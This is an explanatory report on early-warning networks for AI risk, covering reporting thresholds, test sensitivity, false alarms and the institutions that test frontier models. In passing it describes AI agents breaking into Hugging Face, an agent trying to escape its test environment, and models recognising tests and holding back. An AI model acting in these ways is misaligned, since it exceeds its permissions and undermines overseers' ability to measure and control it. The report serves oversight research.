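# Early-warning networks for AI risk: reporting thresholds, data quality and false alarms

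## What an early-warning network for AI risk is and who takes part in one

An early-warning network for AI risk is a group of organisations that test or watch AI systems and report signs of danger to a central body, which checks the reports and passes them to people who can act. The aim is to give those people as much time as possible to respond before the danger becomes public knowledge or does harm.

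*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 proposal by Joe O'Brien and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes a hypothetical case. An AI company tests a model partway through training and finds that it can discover and exploit flaws in the computers of critical infrastructure without human help. The company tells a coordinator inside the US government, who passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA checks the evaluation, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the company tightens security around the model. Federal agencies and the company then use the model to look for flaws in infrastructure so that operators can patch them. A year later, a hostile state builds a model with similar skill and uses it to attack American infrastructure, but the attack achieves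 very little.

The company in this story is a *site*, which is any developer, institute, independent evaluator or monitor that tests or watches AI systems and can send a report. The coordinator is the *central body*, which receives reports, checks them and passes them on. CISA is a *defender*, an organisation that can act on a warning. The company is also a defender once it starts locking down its model. The year between the warning and the attack is the *lead time*.

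O'Brien and colleagues point out that a warning helps only while hostile actors either do not know that the capability exists or cannot get a system that has it. They therefore want sites to report privately first, since a researcher who posts a dangerous finding online may leave everyone else less time to prepare.

### Capability findings and incident reports

An early-warning network carries two kinds of reports. A *capability finding* records what a model can do in a test, before anyone has been harmed. An *incident report* records something an AI system has done in the world. *Near misses* are grouped with incidents. They are events that could have become incidents but did not, such as an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) trying and failing to leave its test environment.

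In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a shorter memo on the same plan, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) built their system around capability findings. They wrote that incident reporting is valuable, but that a capability finding offers the chance to prevent the worst incidents. They wanted a separate process for information about software vulnerabilities and known attackers, which cybersecurity organisations already have channels for sharing.

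However, a capability finding is only as reliable as the test behind it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings of the test. Incident reports come later, but they leave less doubt about what a system can do outside a test. Some events belong in both kinds of report. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in was an incident and also evidence of what such agents can do to other companies. A network that sent the two kinds of report to separate offices could easily miss the connection between them.

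### Right and wrong alarms

An alarm can be right or wrong, and so can silence.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not there |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Correct warning | False alarm (false positive) |
| **No alarm** | Missed warning (false negative) | Correct silence |

Four quantities describe how often each outcome occurs. *Sensitivity* is the share of real dangers that raise an alarm. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that raise one. The *base rate* is the share of all tested cases in which the danger is real. The *predictive value* is the share of alarms that turn out to be real, and it is what a defender with an alarm on the desk most wants to know. It follows from the other three:

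predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

In an invented example, sites test 1,000 cases, and the danger is real in 20 of them. The tests have a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The network raises 18 correct warnings, misses two real dangers and raises 49 false alarms among the 980 harmless cases. Only 18 of its 67 alarms are real, a predictive value of 27%. If the danger were real in 200 of the 1,000 cases, the same tests would produce 180 correct warnings and 40 false alarms, and the predictive value would rise to 82%. A central body may therefore receive mostly false alarms because the danger is rare, not because its tests are bad.

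Sorting real cases into this table is harder than doing the arithmetic. Investigators can often establish what happened after an incident. But if defenders act on a capability finding and then see no attack, they cannot tell from that alone whether the alarm was false or their response worked.

### Where the idea came from

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other institutions argued for using tests as an early warning. They proposed that developers test for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and separately for a model's tendency to use its capabilities for harm. The results would guide decisions about training, release and security, and keep policymakers informed.

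In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 legally required companies developing the most powerful models to report certain test results to the federal government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, received the reports. The order relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that earlier governments had used only for limited surveys of the defence industry, so its legal basis was uncertain. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned in June 2024 that the next administration might overturn the requirement or the courts might strike it down. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

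O'Brien and colleagues wrote their proposal while the order was still in force, drawing on interviews with 66 experts. Their model was coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice in cybersecurity by which someone who discovers a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. They call the sites *finders* and the central body the *coordinator*. They also named four gaps in the American arrangements of the time:

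- The evaluation gap: interviewees doubted that existing tests captured the risks that worried them. A test for one company's model did not always carry over to another's, and no public standard laid down which tests to run.
- The reporting gap: companies feared leaks and legal trouble, and independent researchers had no clear office to write to.
- The coordination gap: BIS received the mandatory reports but had neither the task nor the resources to spread them across government.
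- The defence gap: some risks had no clear owner among the agencies, above all models that act autonomously or deceive.

To close the coordination gap, Kraprayoon and colleagues asked Congress for an office inside BIS with 15 staff and an initial budget of $8 million a year. They expected between 100 and 1,000 reports annually, at first mostly from five to ten companies. That is about seven to 67 reports per staff member, a wide range that suggests the likely volume was poorly understood. They also considered placing the office elsewhere, including in CISA or the US AI Safety Institute. Companies might have been less worried about reporting to the institute because it was not a regulator. If no government office proved possible, an outside organisation such as MITRE, which runs research centres for the federal government, could do the work. The plan covers only American companies and law.

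### Who tests and watches in December 2026

Developers are the most important sites because they see their models first. They are usually also the first defenders, because a developer that finds a dangerous skill can make the model refuse certain tasks or postpone its release. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the signatories committed to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates that the White House announced in December: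 an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and, if all goes to plan, a first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones Reuters reports requires the companies to send warnings to a government agency.

The best-known independent evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do by themselves and has recently begun investigating incidents. It documented the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research and then began to examine incidents at Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers. AVERI, a newer group, is trying to make such work more like financial auditing. It launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, formerly a head of policy research at OpenAI, and its founding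 framework defines four "AI Assurance Levels", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). All of these groups need developers' cooperation to examine anything that has not been released, and NPR describes the relationship as lopsided.

### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models shortly before release. An *embedded evaluator* works inside an AI company and can follow models through training and talk to the people who build them. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised them "employee-like access" at his company.

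Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide contrasted this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of the group's people will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Transluce, a research laboratory, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment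 tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* noted that Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire will also publish some findings.

The terms on which an evaluator takes part matter as much as who it is. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

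Critics replied that this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff beyond the approved list. The critics are right that the access falls short of the promise, but it is still an improvement on what came before. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and one other outside researcher had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and they had to leave much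 of the reading to AI agents whose judgement they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Evaluators working inside a company help a network only if they can share what they find. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information redacted, not to approve the full text of reports. Even under generous terms, publishing a report is a slow way to raise an alarm.

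### Who receives the warnings

Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models themselves and receive information from developers under voluntary agreements. The UK institute is part of the British government's science and technology department. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it was among the first companies to sign agreements with both.

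The American institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its scientists examine unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' August article *Who is Arvind Raman?*. On paper, these roles make it the obvious central body for the United States.

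CAISSI has few resources. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent head. It had stopped publishing its research, and former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The $10 million is barely more than Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted for handling reports alone, and CAISSI also has to pay for its testing out of it. The centre may still pass on warnings in private, but outsiders have no way to check. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, is reviewing how AI companies report breaches and hacks. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it has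 120 days from October to make its recommendations, which suggests they will come in early 2027.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the office. A cross-border network of public institutes began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, but the network is not a clearing house for warnings.

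No single body receives all the warnings. A dangerous finding at one laboratory may reach CAISI or the British institute if it turns up in their tests, the AI Office if it becomes a serious incident, the company's board through an audit, or the public through an assessor's report months later. It may also reach none of them. If two laboratories each noticed a faint sign of the same danger, nobody would have the job of comparing their reports.

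## How a test result becomes a warning

Before a site can warn anyone, it has to decide which test results count as signs of danger. Developers do this in five steps. They choose a route to harm, fix a *danger threshold* (the level of capability at which a model could cause or enable severe harm) and pick tests that serve as proxies for the danger. Then they set an *alert threshold*, a lower score that triggers a warning, and decide how often to retest. When it launched its safety framework in May 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model became dangerous. Its tests for skill at cyberattacks illustrate each step.

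### From a route to harm to a test

Google DeepMind started by studying more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, data theft and state espionage, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Its staff divided each attack into seven phases, from scouting the target to achieving the attacker's final aim. One or two experts per case then estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI might foreseeably automate.

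Google DeepMind calls its danger thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the cyberattack threshold when it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Because this threshold is defined by harm in the world, a test score alone can't show whether a model has reached it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating such thresholds can be challenging.

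The tests are therefore stand-ins for real-world risk. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind uses a set of hacking challenges pitched at the level of an experienced professional, and estimates from the results how much the model would reduce the cost of an attack. Its tests for biological weapons are less closely linked to the risk. The multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that an attacker would need but that would not be enough for an attack, so a low score is mildly reassuring but a high score is only weak evidence of danger. Experts therefore also ask the model open-ended questions and try to extract dangerous help from it in realistic scenarios. The company still describes the gap between these tests and real-world risk as an open question. It has looked at early results from a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory work with help from language models or from the internet alone.

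### Setting the alarm early enough

A model can pass the danger threshold between two rounds of tests. The alert threshold therefore has to be low enough that a model just below it in one round cannot reach the danger threshold before the next.

The margin between the alert threshold and the danger threshold depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose the danger threshold is a task length of 40 hours, meaning that the model completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 40 hours. If the measured task length doubles every four months and the site tests every three months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.68, between tests. The alert threshold therefore has to be 40 ÷ 1.68, or about 24 hours.

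This margin only just works. A model that scores 23.7 hours raises no alarm, and by the next test it is almost at 40. The alarm then sounds with hardly any lead time left. If defenders need at least two months to prepare, the site has to allow for five months of growth instead of three, and the alert threshold falls to 17 hours. The same arithmetic gives the following thresholds for other retest intervals:

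| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Alert threshold | Alert threshold with two months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.19 times | 34 hours | 24 hours |
| 3 months | 1.68 times | 24 hours | 17 hours |
| 6 months | 2.83 times | 14 hours | 10 hours |
| 12 months | 8 times | 5 hours | 3.5 hours |

These figures assume that the measurement and the forecast are exact. If a model's true task length could be 25% above its score, the 24-hour threshold has to come down to 19 hours. If growth speeds up so that task length doubles every three months, a model that just missed the 24-hour alert would pass 40 hours about three weeks before its next test. A site can allow for such errors by lowering the alert threshold further, but it will then raise more false alarms.

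Under its current policy, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, rather than on a fixed calendar. Later versions get another full assessment only if they have improved enough to undermine the case that their risks are acceptable. Staff check for such improvements after each round of post-training, the later stage of a model's training. They set alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, and may move the thresholds or test more often if progress makes the margin too small. The framework does not specify the size of the margin.

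Testing at each release makes sense if capability jumps with each new model, but the margin then has to cover the largest likely jump. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the documents it publishes about each model, dates the Gemini 3.1 Pro card to 19 February 2026. Gemini 4 Argon, the next model in the list that Google presented as its new frontier model, followed more than seven months later, with several smaller Flash models in between. At the growth rate in the example, seven months would multiply task length by 3.4. Unless it had fully assessed one of the Flash models, a site would have needed an alert threshold of 12 hours to be sure of catching the change.

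### Which alerts have fired

Several leading Google DeepMind models have triggered the company's cyber alert, starting with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of the company's benchmark, but completed none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. The company reached the same conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro, although that model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, according to the extract in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

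An alert that stays on for several models in a row no longer shows how much of the margin is left. The company then depends on harder tests and expert judgement, unless it adds a second alert closer to the danger.

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but further analysis convinced the company that it had not. The company then revised its framework to focus more directly on expected harm in the real world. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold under the new rules, even though it clearly beat Deep Think on one test of planning for DNA cloning. Its score on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories showed no significant change. The new method may well be better, but an outsider cannot treat the absence of an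 alert as evidence that the danger had receded. The company kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

Gemini 4 Argon seems to have come closer to the danger thresholds. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that the summary of Google's safety assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds". When Google DeepMind cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, its policy is to apply the safeguards for that level. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reported that Google first released a version without the usual cyber restrictions to a group of trusted cyber defenders. This gave them time to find and fix flaws before the wider public got access to the model.

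When a model triggers an alert at Google DeepMind, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, usually involving stronger safeguards. If they judge that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, they may move the alert threshold instead. In the first version of the framework, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before the right safeguards were ready, it would pause further deployment or development, or take extra measures such as more precise tests. Version 3.1 does not link alerts to a pause.

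Raising the threshold is reasonable if it was too low, but a company under pressure to release a model would also want to raise it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. An alert also does not oblige the company to tell a central body. Google DeepMind "aims" to inform governments once a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, which is too late for an early warning.

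### What happens when tests can miss the danger

The 24-hour alert threshold in the example works only if every model whose actual capability is above the threshold also scores above it. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) asked what happens when tests sometimes miss a capability that a model has.

Every danger has a place on a single scale of severity, y. Each AI system has a true position on this scale, which the testers cannot see. Each test checks for danger at one level, and the testers' estimate is the highest level at which a test finds it. No test above the system's true level ever finds danger. Tests below that level can miss it, and how often they find it depends on the *test-sensitivity rate*, r(y), which is high where the testers have good tests and low where they have few or poor ones.

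Suppose that a system has passed a threshold y* and now stands at level y. To find the chance that the testers notice, cut the stretch between y* and y into thin slices. In a slice of width du at level u, the tests detect the danger with probability r(u) × du. The testers miss the crossing only if the tests fail in every slice. Multiplying all those chances of failure together and subtracting the result from one gives:

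probability of detection = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

If the rate has the same value k everywhere and the system has passed the threshold by a margin m, the chance that the testers notice is 1 − exp(−km). With k = 2, they have a 63% chance of noticing a system that is half a unit past the threshold, 86% at one unit and 95% at 1.5 units. With k = 0.5, they reach 95% only at six units. When k = 2, a site that wants to be 95% sure of raising the alarm before a system reaches the danger threshold therefore has to set its alert threshold 1.5 units below the danger threshold.

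The earlier example shows how the two margins combine. Suppose one unit on the scale is one doubling of task length and k = 2. An alert threshold of 24 hours is 0.75 doublings below the danger threshold of 40 hours. Even a test run at the moment the system reached 40 hours would have only a 78% chance of raising the alarm. To raise that chance to 95%, the site would need a margin of 1.5 doublings, or an alert threshold of 14 hours. Since the last test before the crossing might take place almost three months earlier, the site would need another 0.75 doublings. The alert threshold would then be about eight hours, a fifth of the danger threshold.

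### Bias, lag and competition

Bova and colleagues used simulations to study two kinds of failure. *Bias* is the gap between the testers' average estimate and the true level of danger, and in their model the estimate is always too low. *Lag* is the time between when danger crosses the threshold and when testers detect it. In the basic simulations, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10 and grows by one unit per time step, and the threshold is 5. The results match the formula with k = 2 for strong tests and k = 0.5 for weak ones.

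| Test coverage | Strong tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate at every level | Almost no missed crossings; average lag 0.5 steps | Just under 10% missed; average lag 1.5 steps |
| Rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 | About 10% missed; average lag just under 0.5 steps | 40% missed; average lag 1.27 steps |
| Same fall, with the danger threshold above level 6 | More than 80% missed; average lag about 1 step | More than 80% missed; average lag about 1 step |

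With weak tests, the average lag gets shorter in the second row because it covers only crossings that the testers eventually notice, and many of the late detections have turned into misses. Anyone who judged a network by its average lag alone would conclude that it had improved, even though its tests had become worse.

Bias follows a similar pattern. When the test-sensitivity rate k is constant, the underestimate settles at 1/k, which is half a unit for strong tests and two units for weak ones. The underestimate grows quickly once systems move beyond the well-tested part of the scale. Concentrating tests on the most severe dangers does not solve the problem. When nearly all the effort went above level 6, testers badly underestimated systems approaching the danger threshold and detected the crossing about one step later.

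Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also warn against waiting, because a site that starts late has to build the same tests in less time and knows less about how fast the danger is growing.

In the simulation of competition, spending on new tests starts high and falls quickly as laboratories race to release their models. The early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, and the bias even shrinks. This pattern is dangerous because the tests look most trustworthy shortly before the systems outgrow them. A large bias then appears just past the danger threshold, and the testers have very little chance of noticing that the systems have crossed it.

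The researchers built the fall in spending into the simulation, so the simulation does not show that competition causes it. They assumed the fall because earlier models of technology races predict that developers will cut spending on safety, and because laboratories had given outside evaluators little time. They expected spending to decline if there was no outside evaluation, so the embedded evaluators who started work in late 2026 might slow the decline. Their result is best read as describing what happens if testing budgets fail to keep up.

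### Where the model departs from real testing

The assumption that danger can be measured on a single scale is the easiest to doubt. Shevlane (2023), in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, expected the most dangerous cases to combine several capabilities. For example, Google DeepMind researchers argue that a model would need both basic awareness of its own situation and a top human's skill at evading oversight to do severe harm by sabotage. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of 11 challenges on situational awareness and one of four on evading oversight. There is no natural way to place these two results on a single scale. A site can apply the formula to each capability separately, but it may then miss a dangerous combination in which neither capability sets off its own alarm.

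Bova and colleagues also treat test results as a lower bound. A model that completes a dangerous task can certainly do it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or not have shown it in the test. Google DeepMind tries to narrow the gap between measured and full ability through *elicitation*, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do in a test, for example by giving it tools and more computing power. But a company deciding whether to release a model wants to know what the model cannot do, which was the difficulty with Deep Think. That requires an upper bound, and Bova and colleagues leave estimating one to later research.

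If k were 2, the formula would give a system 1.5 units past a threshold only a 5% chance of escaping notice, so a clean result would be good evidence that no system had gone that far. But nobody knows k for real tests. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and concluded that they could not readily translate the results into a test-sensitivity rate. Without that rate, a site cannot calculate how strong the evidence from a clean result is.

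The formula also depends on tests failing independently, but one cause can spoil many tests at once. For example, a model might recognise that it is being tested and hold back. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes a section of its weapons assessment to this possibility. thezvi says that Argon is much more aware of being tested than earlier Gemini models, though the evidence on how far this affects the results is mixed. If there were a 10% chance that such a cause defeated every test, the chance of detection could not exceed 90%, however low the site set its alert threshold.

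The model's most serious omission is that its tests never overstate the danger. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that real tests can produce false positives and suggest relaxing the assumption in later work. They also list the dismissal of early warnings as false positives among the barriers to good testing. But in their model no warning is ever false, so every such dismissal is a mistake, and testers could set the alert threshold at zero without any disadvantage.

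Suppose we change the model so that tests above a system's true level wrongly find danger at a rate of 0.1 per unit, again an invented figure. With five units of tests above the alert threshold, a harmless system just below it has a 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%, chance of setting off a false alarm. Lowering the threshold by one unit and testing the added stretch equally well raises that chance to 45% for a system just below the new threshold. A site can use the detection formula to work out how large a margin it needs to catch a real danger, but not to decide whether that margin is worth the false alarms.

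## Choosing a threshold: missed warnings against false alarms

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar in the 1940s and 1950s, describes the trade-off between missed warnings and false alarms. It also shows where to set the threshold, given an estimate of the harm each kind of error does.

### Why one test cannot reduce both errors

Suppose a site gives the same test to many AI systems. Dangerous systems usually score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap. Some harmless systems score well because they have skills that help in the test but not in a real attack, and some dangerous systems score badly because the testers have not brought out everything they can do. Lowering the alert threshold therefore catches more dangerous systems but also flags more harmless ones, while raising it does the reverse.

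In this illustration, harmless systems score 50 on average and dangerous ones score 70. The scores in each group form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Alert threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 50% |
| 55 | 93% | 31% |
| 60 | 84% | 16% |
| 65 | 69% | 7% |
| 70 | 50% | 2% |

Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. It runs from the bottom left, where the site never raises an alarm, to the top right, where it always does. A worthless test gives a diagonal line, because it flags dangerous and harmless systems equally often. The better the test, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner.

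Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both missed warnings and false alarms, a site needs a better test. If better elicitation raised the average score of dangerous systems to 80 and left harmless ones at 50, a threshold of 65 would catch 93% of the dangerous systems with a false-alarm rate of 7%. Confirmatory tests and reports from several sites can also improve this trade-off.

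### What each error costs

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, given everything the site knows. A false alarm costs C_F and a missed warning costs C_M. If the site raises the alarm, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. If it stays silent, its expected cost is p × C_M. It should therefore raise the alarm when

p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F

which is the same as

p > C_F ÷ (C_F + C_M)

If a missed warning and a false alarm do equal harm, the site should raise the alarm when the danger is more likely than not. If a missed warning does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. At that probability, the site accepts 50 false alarms for each real danger it catches.

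C_M includes only the harm that a warning would prevent, so an alarm that nobody can act on is not worth raising. If defenders could prevent only a fifth of the harm in this example, a missed warning would do ten times as much harm as a false alarm, and the threshold would rise to 9%.

The 2% threshold is a probability, and the test score that corresponds to it depends on the base rate. If 1% of systems are dangerous, a result has to be about twice as likely to come from a dangerous system as from a harmless one to raise the probability to 2%. In the illustration above, that happens at a score of about 63. If 10% of systems were dangerous, the same 2% threshold would correspond to a score of about 51.

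Estimates of the harm from a missed warning or a false alarm are guesses, especially for disasters that have never happened. If the harm from a catastrophe is treated as infinite, the threshold falls to zero, the site raises the alarm for every system, and testing is pointless. Even with rough estimates, the rule is useful for checking whether a policy makes sense. For example, a company that waits until it is 50% sure of a danger before raising the alarm is acting as if a missed warning were no worse than a false alarm.

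### When the danger is rare

Suppose sites run 1,000 tests and the danger is real in 1% of them. With a sensitivity of 90%, the tests catch nine of the ten real dangers. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, they also flag about 50 of the 990 harmless cases. About 9 of the 59 warnings are therefore real, a predictive value of about 15%.

Whether defenders should respond to alarms that have a 15% chance of being real depends on how much more harmful a missed warning is than a false alarm. If it is 50 times as harmful, the threshold for responding is a 2% chance, so defenders should take every one of these alarms seriously. If it is only five times as harmful, the threshold is 17%, and defenders would do slightly better to ignore them.

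Halving the false-alarm rate cuts false alarms to about 25 and raises the predictive value to 27%, but how the site achieves this matters. The table below gives each false alarm a weight of 1 and each missed warning a weight of 50. The third row assumes that scores follow bell curves, as before. All figures are illustrative.

| Test | Correct warnings | Missed warnings | False alarms | Predictive value | Total cost |
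|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 9 | 1 | 50 | 15% | 100 |
| Better test with half the false-alarm rate | 9 | 1 | 25 | 27% | 75 |
| Original test with a higher alert threshold | 8.3 | 1.7 | 25 | 25% | 108 |
| Better test with 100% sensitivity | 10 | 0 | 50 | 17% | 50 |

Raising a site's alert threshold greatly improves its predictive value (the share of alerts that are real), but increases its total losses because the site misses more dangers. A test that catches every danger halves total losses but hardly changes the predictive value. Defenders see false alarms but not missed warnings, so they may well press for a higher threshold even when it leaves them worse off.

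### Different thresholds for different responses

The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. A confidential report to a central body may take a few days of staff time, while a public warning or a halt to training can cost a company a great deal. A network can therefore use a low threshold for reports and higher ones for more drastic steps.

Suppose a missed warning costs 1,000 units. A false alarm costs one unit if it leads only to a confidential report, 20 if the developer restricts some uses of the model, and 200 if it halts the project publicly. The cost rule gives thresholds of 0.1% for the report, 2% for the restrictions and 17% for the halt.

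*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a hypothetical government project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive area. It recommends a "significant buffer" between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would trigger a pause, and very conservative reporting thresholds while the science of testing is immature.

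The low threshold creates work for the central body. In the first illustration, reporting every system that scored above 50 would produce about 505 reports from 1,000 tests with ten real dangers. The 15-person office that Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed would receive about 34 reports per staff member, nearly all of them false alarms. The office could manage that if most reports needed only a quick check, but not if each one needed a new round of testing.

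The low threshold also depends on keeping reports confidential. If a report leaks, a false alarm that should have meant a few days' work can damage a company's reputation or delay a release. Sites that expect leaks will have reason to wait until they are more certain before reporting.

### How OpenAI has used precaution

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has two main thresholds, High and Critical. Between July 2025 and August 2026, the company repeatedly treated a model as having crossed one of these thresholds before establishing that it had.

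The first model OpenAI treated this way was ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code to carry out tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats it as High in biology and chemistry. In biology, this means the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" of this. It reasoned that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together carry a model across it. This makes sense, because a company that compared each model only with the previous one might never see a change large enough to trigger a warning.

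The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave the agent ten hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. But the agent scored below the median expert at finding errors in published laboratory procedures, and outside experts found that some of its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. An independent review, *ChatGPT Agent*, concluded that the agent performed similarly to past models such as o3. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, nevertheless praised the precautionary decision. OpenAI made the same decision about GPT-5 the following month.

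The safeguards for ChatGPT agent use one program to pick out conversations about biology and a slower program to check those for dangerous content. OpenAI set the first program's threshold to catch at least 95% of conversations about biology. In tests it caught 96%, and 74% of the conversations it flagged were about biology. A false alarm at this stage does little harm, since it only leads to another automatic check. The slower program caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set of examples, and 65% of its alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms could be far lower in ordinary use, where dangerous requests are presumably much rarer than in the test set. OpenAI accepted that the system would sometimes block harmless uses.

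In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model had passed all three of the company's "canary thresholds", which are alert thresholds on tests of finding and exploiting flaws, attacking a simulated network from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI considers passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so a model that fails any of them is below the danger threshold, but one that passes them all may not have crossed it.

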